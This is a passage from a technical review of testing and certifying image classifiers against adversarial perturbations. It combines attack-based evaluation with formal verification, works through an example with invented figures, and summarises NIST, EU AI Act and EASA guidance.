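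The comparison was also uneven because Deshmukh and colleagues trained the adversarial network at 8/255 but the interval network at 2/255. They do not report searching for good settings. Two of their five test budgets, 0.001 and 0.002, are smaller than one brightness step, so an attacker limited to ordinary image files could not change the picture at those budgets.

The high figures for adversarial training are doubtful too. The study reports 94% certified accuracy for the PGD-trained network at a budget of 0.001. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the network's clean accuracy on those images, which the study doesn't report, would have to be at least 94%. The best RobustBench entry has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, and CNN7 reaches only 91.27% with ordinary training. A fully connected network with 191,000 weights is very unlikely to match them after adversarial training at 8/255.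 The figures may be this high because they leave out images that the network misclassified to begin with.

The MNIST results contain a contradiction. For the interval-trained network, certified accuracy rises from 18% at a budget of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A proof at 0.08 also covers every smaller budget, so certified accuracy can't rise with the budget if the network and images stay the same. The study drew 512 images for each budget, but chance differences between samples of that size would be a few percentage points, not 60.

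*Veriphi* therefore doesn't show that adversarial training is the better way to get certificates on CIFAR-10. But some adversarially trained networks can be partly certified, including Xiao and colleagues' sparse networks and De Palma's TinyImageNet network, which was certified on 17.4% of the first 500 images. Mao and colleagues reported "about 0" for a similar network, but they used only ten images, too few to rule out a figure like 17.4%. The student that De Palma trained with bounds still did better than the adversarially trained network, with 32.6% certified accuracy on the same 500 images.

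### Where the lost accuracy goes

Training for certificates lowers clean accuracy much more than adversarial training does. With ordinary training, CNN7 classifies 91.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy falls by about 3 points with adversarial training and about 13 with MTL-IBP, which trains for certificates. At 8/255, the drops are about 13 and 37 points. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, accuracy with MTL-IBP is only a third of a point lower than with ordinary training.

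Mangal and colleagues argue that certification itself need not reduce accuracy. If pictures of different classes are far enough apart, a classifier exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify from a limit on how fast its scores can change. This does not prove that anyone can train such a classifier. At 2/255, however, the diffusion-based smoothed classifier in the previous section gives their view practical support. It certifies about as many pictures as AD-CERT and its clean accuracy is 12 points higher, although it benefited from extra pretraining and its proofs are probabilistic.

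Loose bounds explain much of the loss at small budgets. To keep the intervals narrow, training has to restrict the network's weights and switch off many neurons, which leaves the network less able to tell classes apart. Mao and colleagues compared interval bounds with much tighter ones and found that, at small budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest intervals, which means that training had restricted them least. Replacing pure intervals with MTL-IBP at 2/255 raised clean accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 8 on the same architecture, so that part of the loss was due to the training method rather than to certification.

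Network size seems to matter less. CNN7 is small, but it can reach 91% on clean images, so its capacity alone doesn't explain a fall to 54%. Kaulen and colleagues also tried shallower, deeper, narrower and wider versions at 2/255. The wide version gave very good trade-offs, but for SABR more than half of the best networks had the standard width. They stopped the verifier after 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

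At 8/255 the cause is still unclear. Interval training, SABR, MTL-IBP and both teacher-based methods all certify between 35% and 36%, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this budget has stalled. SortNet, whose design prevents any score from changing by more than the largest pixel change, certifies 40.39%, so 36% is not a limit on certification in general. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this budget. But SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.84%, about the same as the ReLU networks', and it does much worse than them at 2/255. No method with a deterministic certificate has yet avoided the loss of clean accuracy at 8/255.

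## Choosing and combining the methods

Since neither attacks nor proofs are enough by themselves, developers usually use both. Attacks make the classifier fail on some images, a verifier proves it robust on others, and the rest remain unsettled. Running the methods in the right order saves computing time and leaves fewer images unsettled.

### One procedure, in order

1. Write down the specification: the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows, and which ordinary changes, such as blur or rotation, the classifier should also withstand. Set aside test images that will play no part in training or tuning.
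2. Run a cheap attack, such as PGD with 20 steps, on every development image that the network classifies correctly. Run AutoAttack on the survivors, and then an adaptive attack on whatever is left.
3. Generate wider tests with transformations or a generative model, and have people check the labels.
4. Retrain the network, using adversarial training if accuracy under attack matters most and certified training if the user needs proofs. Add the ordinary changes that caused errors.
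5. Search again, now on the test images, and include attacks that the training did not use. At least one should need no gradients.
6. Run a verifier on the images that survive, starting with the quickest bounds and setting a time limit for each image.
7. Report how many images are proved robust, how many fail and how many remain undecided, together with the specification and the time limit.

The developer has to choose the verifier before retraining, because each kind needs a different kind of network. Li and colleagues explain that a network trained for randomised smoothing may classify noisy images well but have many unstable neurons, which makes it hard to verify with linear bounds. A network trained on linear bounds has not learned to handle noise, so smoothing can certify little about it.

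Yan and colleagues' experiments showed that retraining on a fixed collection of failures is not enough. The search for failures after retraining needs attacks that the network has not already learned to resist.

### Why the attacks come first

An attack can show within seconds that an image is vulnerable, because one misclassified point inside the perturbation ball is enough to prove it. A sound verifier can never prove such an image robust, and even a complete verifier may have to split the problem into many cases before it finds the failure.

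Suppose the attacks take 5 seconds per image and the verifier has a limit of 300 seconds per image. Attacking 930 images takes about 78 minutes. If the attacks succeed on 210 of them, the verifier can skip those images, which saves up to 17.5 hours. The actual saving is usually smaller, because the verifier would have found some of these failures before the time limit, and many verifiers already run their own attack.

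Deshmukh and colleagues report that running attacks before attempting proofs cut the average time per MNIST image from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. The attacks settled 40% of the images, but the time spent on proofs fell by 88%, so either those images were unusually slow to verify or something else also changed.

For the same reason, quick proof methods should come before slow ones. Interval or linear bounds may prove robustness for the easy images almost at once, so branch and bound is needed only for the rest.

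### A worked example with 1,000 images

Suppose a developer has retrained a small classifier and tests it on 1,000 new images drawn at random. (All the numbers are invented.) It classifies 930 correctly. A short PGD attack makes it misclassify 170 of these, AutoAttack another 30 and an adaptive attack another 10, which leaves 720. A complete verifier with a limit of 300 seconds per image proves 480 of them robust, finds counterexamples for 15 and runs out of time on 225.

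| Stage | Proved robust | Known failures | Undecided | True robust accuracy on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0 | 70 | 930 | 0–93.0% |
| After short PGD | 0 | 240 | 760 | 0–76.0% |
| After AutoAttack | 0 | 270 | 730 | 0–73.0% |
| After the adaptive attack | 0 | 280 | 720 | 0–72.0% |
| After the verifier | 480 | 295 | 225 | 48.0–70.5% |

The 70 images that the network misclassified at the start count as failures throughout. True robust accuracy is 48.0% if none of the 225 undecided images is robust and 70.5% if all of them are. The verifier raised the lower limit from zero to 48.0%, and its 15 counterexamples lowered the upper limit by 1.5 points.

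All the percentages should be calculated from the full 1,000 images. The certified accuracy is therefore 48%, because 480 images have proofs. Dividing 480 by the 930 correctly classified images would overstate it as 51.6%, and dividing by the 720 that survived the attack would overstate it as 66.7%.

The range of 48.0% to 70.5% applies to these 1,000 images. For new images from the same source, the developer has to add sampling error. At the lower end, the usual approximation at 95% confidence is

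$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{1000}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 percentage points. The upper end also has an error of about 3 points, so the range for new images is roughly 45% to 73%. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not rely on this approximation, gives a more cautious 4.3 points at each end.

The developer should work on the 225 undecided images before testing more images. Testing 10,000 images would reduce the sampling error to about 1 point, but the gap due to undecided images would probably still be about 22 points, and the timeouts alone would take almost eight days instead of 19 hours.

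### What a further step would change

The next table starts from the final row of the previous one and shows three different things the developer might do next.

| Next step | Invented result | Proved robust | Known failures | Undecided | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack | Breaks 40 undecided images | 480 | 335 | 185 | 48.0–66.5% |
| Longer verification | Proves 90 more and breaks 10 | 570 | 305 | 125 | 57.0–69.5% |
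| Retraining, followed by attacks only | 910 correct, of which attacks break 150 | 0 | 240 | 760 | 0–76.0% |

#### A stronger attack

A stronger attack can lower the upper limit, and it is also worth running on some of the 480 certified images as a check on the verifier and the setup. If it succeeds on any of them, the attack exceeded the budget, the two programs prepared the image differently, or the verifier has a bug like those found in tests with planted counterexamples.

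A tester can also look for bugs in a verifier without finding a misclassification. Ladner and colleagues describe how the verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the resulting values with the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds reveals an error in the verifier. This check catches only errors that the samples expose, so it does not prove that the verifier is sound.

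#### Longer verification

Giving the verifier more time can move both limits, but it is hard to predict by how much. The developer could pick 40 of the 225 undecided images at random and give the verifier up to an hour on each. If it proves 24 of them, it could probably prove about 60% of the others. This takes at most 40 hours, instead of 225 for the whole group. The result is only an estimate, and the images outside the sample remain undecided.

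Faster algorithms are unlikely to remove the problem completely. Li and colleagues cite a theorem about polynomial-time verifiers, whose running time grows only moderately with network size. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no such verifier can always certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would. The theorem concerns the worst case, so progress is still possible on networks trained to be easy to verify.

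#### Retraining

Retraining invalidates all 480 certificates, because each proof applies only to the weights the verifier used. The retrained network in the table may well be more robust than the old one, since 760 images survive the attacks instead of 720, but its lower limit is zero until the verifier has run again.

In principle, an old proof can sometimes be used to show that an image is still robust after retraining. Suppose the proof shows that the margin stays above 0.4 throughout the ball. If retraining changed no score in the ball by more than 0.1, the margin has fallen by at most 0.2, so the image is still robust. However, showing that the scores changed this little at every point in the ball is another verification problem, and repeating the original proof is usually simpler.

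The inputs that the old network misclassified also need retesting on the new one. They make a quick first test, because a new network that still fails on them has not improved much. Passing is only weak evidence of robustness.

Smaller changes can also invalidate a certificate. Developers often store weights with fewer bits or remove small weights to fit a network on a device, and they may change how the software resizes pictures. They should therefore run the final verification on the version they will deploy.

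### Using the verifier's counterexamples

The 15 counterexamples show where the attacks fall short. The developer should first confirm each one by running the picture through the deployed software and checking that it lies within the budget. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers of the 2026 competition did much the same when they ignored the outputs that tools reported and recomputed them from the inputs.

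A verifier usually treats pixel values as continuous, so its counterexample may use values that an ordinary image file cannot store. It therefore also helps to round the picture to whole brightness levels and run it through the classifier again. If rounding restores the correct answer, the original specification is still false, but an attacker who can only upload image files may be unable to exploit the failure. The developer may then want to write a specification for whole brightness levels.

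To find out why the attacks missed a confirmed failure, the developer can start PGD close to it. If PGD reaches the failure, more random starts may be enough to find others like it. If PGD moves away, the loss or the gradients may be misleading. The developer can then run the improved attack on the 225 undecided images and use it in the next round of training.

The developer should keep the 15 pictures out of the training data, or the 1,000 images will no longer be a fair test. The developer can instead run the verifier on some training images and train on the counterexamples it finds. Verifiers usually find too few counterexamples to make a useful training set, so they are more valuable for improving the attack.

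### Which method to use first

Few developers need every step of the procedure, and the best place to start depends on the network and the threat.

| Situation | What comes first | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access only | A black-box attack | That particular images fail | That the other images are safe |
| Small network in a safety-critical device | A quick attack and then a complete verifier, with certified training if too few proofs succeed | That no change within the ball causes an error on the proved images | Safety on other images or under other changes |
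| ImageNet-scale network | AutoAttack, then randomised smoothing if the user needs a guarantee | An upper bound from AutoAttack, and a certified $\ell_2$ radius from smoothing | Protection against large $\ell_\infty$ changes |
| Natural variation without an attacker | Random samples of the expected changes, then generated tests | How often those changes cause errors, and which kinds are worst | The error rate for changes nobody thought of |
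| Active attacker | An adaptive attack, then adversarial training | Whether the network withstands the best attack tried so far | Safety from better attacks or other kinds of change |
| Tight budget | Short PGD on about 200 images, with some blurs and rotations | That a weak network is not worth more work | That a network which passes is robust |

#### Query access only

A tester without access to a classifier's weights can still learn a good deal about its weaknesses by querying it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Testing 1,000 images could still take up to a million queries, which the service may charge for or block.

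Randomised smoothing also works with query access, but the certificate covers only the tester's own vote over the service's answers to noisy copies of an image, not the original service. The tester may also need to run each noisy copy through a denoiser before sending it to the service.

#### A small network in a safety-critical device

Complete verification is most useful here because the verifier leaves fewer images undecided when the network is small. The device could extend the guarantee beyond the test images by running the verifier on every incoming image and sending those without a proof to a person or a backup system.

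In the worked example, that would mean handing over 450 to 520 of every 1,000 pictures. The exact number depends on how many of the network's 70 wrong answers the verifier also certifies. The scheme can take up to 300 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a vehicle, though it might suit a laboratory instrument.

#### An ImageNet-scale network

In Li and colleagues' leaderboard, which ends in August 2022, all the ImageNet results for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes come from randomised smoothing. The best certified accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 is 38.2%. Verifiers have since succeeded only on selected cases for VGG-16.

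The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy can't be combined with the original network's accuracy under AutoAttack. The tester has to attack the smoothed classifier itself to get an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

#### Natural variation without an attacker

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns differences between the training data and the images a system receives in use. To estimate an error rate, a tester should sample these differences at random, in about the proportions expected in use.

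A directed search cannot supply this rate, but it is better at finding rare failures. Kohli and colleagues tested agents in simulated environments and found failures within minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover or missed entirely. Those agents were not image classifiers, but classifier failures that depend on rare combinations of blur, angle and lighting are also hard to find by random testing.

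#### An active attacker

The developer should find out what attackers do before choosing a budget. According to NIST, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of someone else. All of these change the image far more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

NIST also reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. The study is good evidence that real attackers use visible changes. It is weaker evidence that they avoid optimised ones, because it looked only at cases where the classifier was uncertain, and optimised attacks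 often make a classifier confidently wrong.

A developer facing such attackers should therefore test and train on masks and cropped pictures as well as small pixel changes.

#### A tight budget

A short PGD attack on 200 images is enough to reject a weak network. The sampling error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points, which hardly matters if the attack succeeds on almost every image. A developer can save much more money by starting from a published robust network, if one fits the task, instead of training one. The savings are best spent on a stronger attack, because the short one will have missed some failures.

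### What official guidance requires

Current guidance from NIST, the EU's AI Act and the EU's aviation safety agency does not require formal proof of robustness. It generally favours testing but leaves the choice of method largely to developers.

#### NIST

NIST's report on attacks and defences, *AI 100-2 E2025*, advises developers to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks. It names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three classes of defence that have proved resilient. It also lists their drawbacks, including lower accuracy for the first two and heavy computation for formal verification.

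NIST describes the report as voluntary guidance. It therefore recommends testing, treats proof as one option and requires neither.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). Whether a system is legally high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Backup systems or fail-safe plans may provide some of the required robustness.

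The article treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them. They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article does not mention accuracy under attack. It sets no budget and names neither a test nor a method of proof. (Article 9, on risk management, does require testing, but it does not prescribe an attack either.)

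The European Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, and technical standards are meant to supply more detail. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because those standards are late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

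Systems already on the market before the relevant date get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. Until the standards arrive, providers can offer useful evidence by reporting the specification, the attacks and the numbers of proved, failed and undecided images. Nobody can yet say whether a particular robust accuracy will count as "appropriate".

#### Aviation

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to civil aviation through the EU's separate aviation rules. In response to those requirements, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. A second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the specifications to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

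EASA has also studied formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verifiers. In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published the results of a joint project, ForMuLA. They concluded that formal methods can help assess a model's stability and robustness for several certification objectives. They recommended no particular tool and said the methods needed further development to handle models with many inputs.

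Collins Aerospace (2023) describes formal methods as a proposed "anticipated means of compliance", meaning an optional way to meet an objective. Its demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, so it is only indirect evidence for image classifiers.

Testing is better established in EASA's approach. A paper EASA presented in 2026 lists verification and validation, robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence for AI assurance. "Verification" has a broader meaning there than in neural network research, and includes tests and reviews. Developers of aviation classifiers should therefore expect to supply test results, and can add proofs as evidence where the network is small enough.
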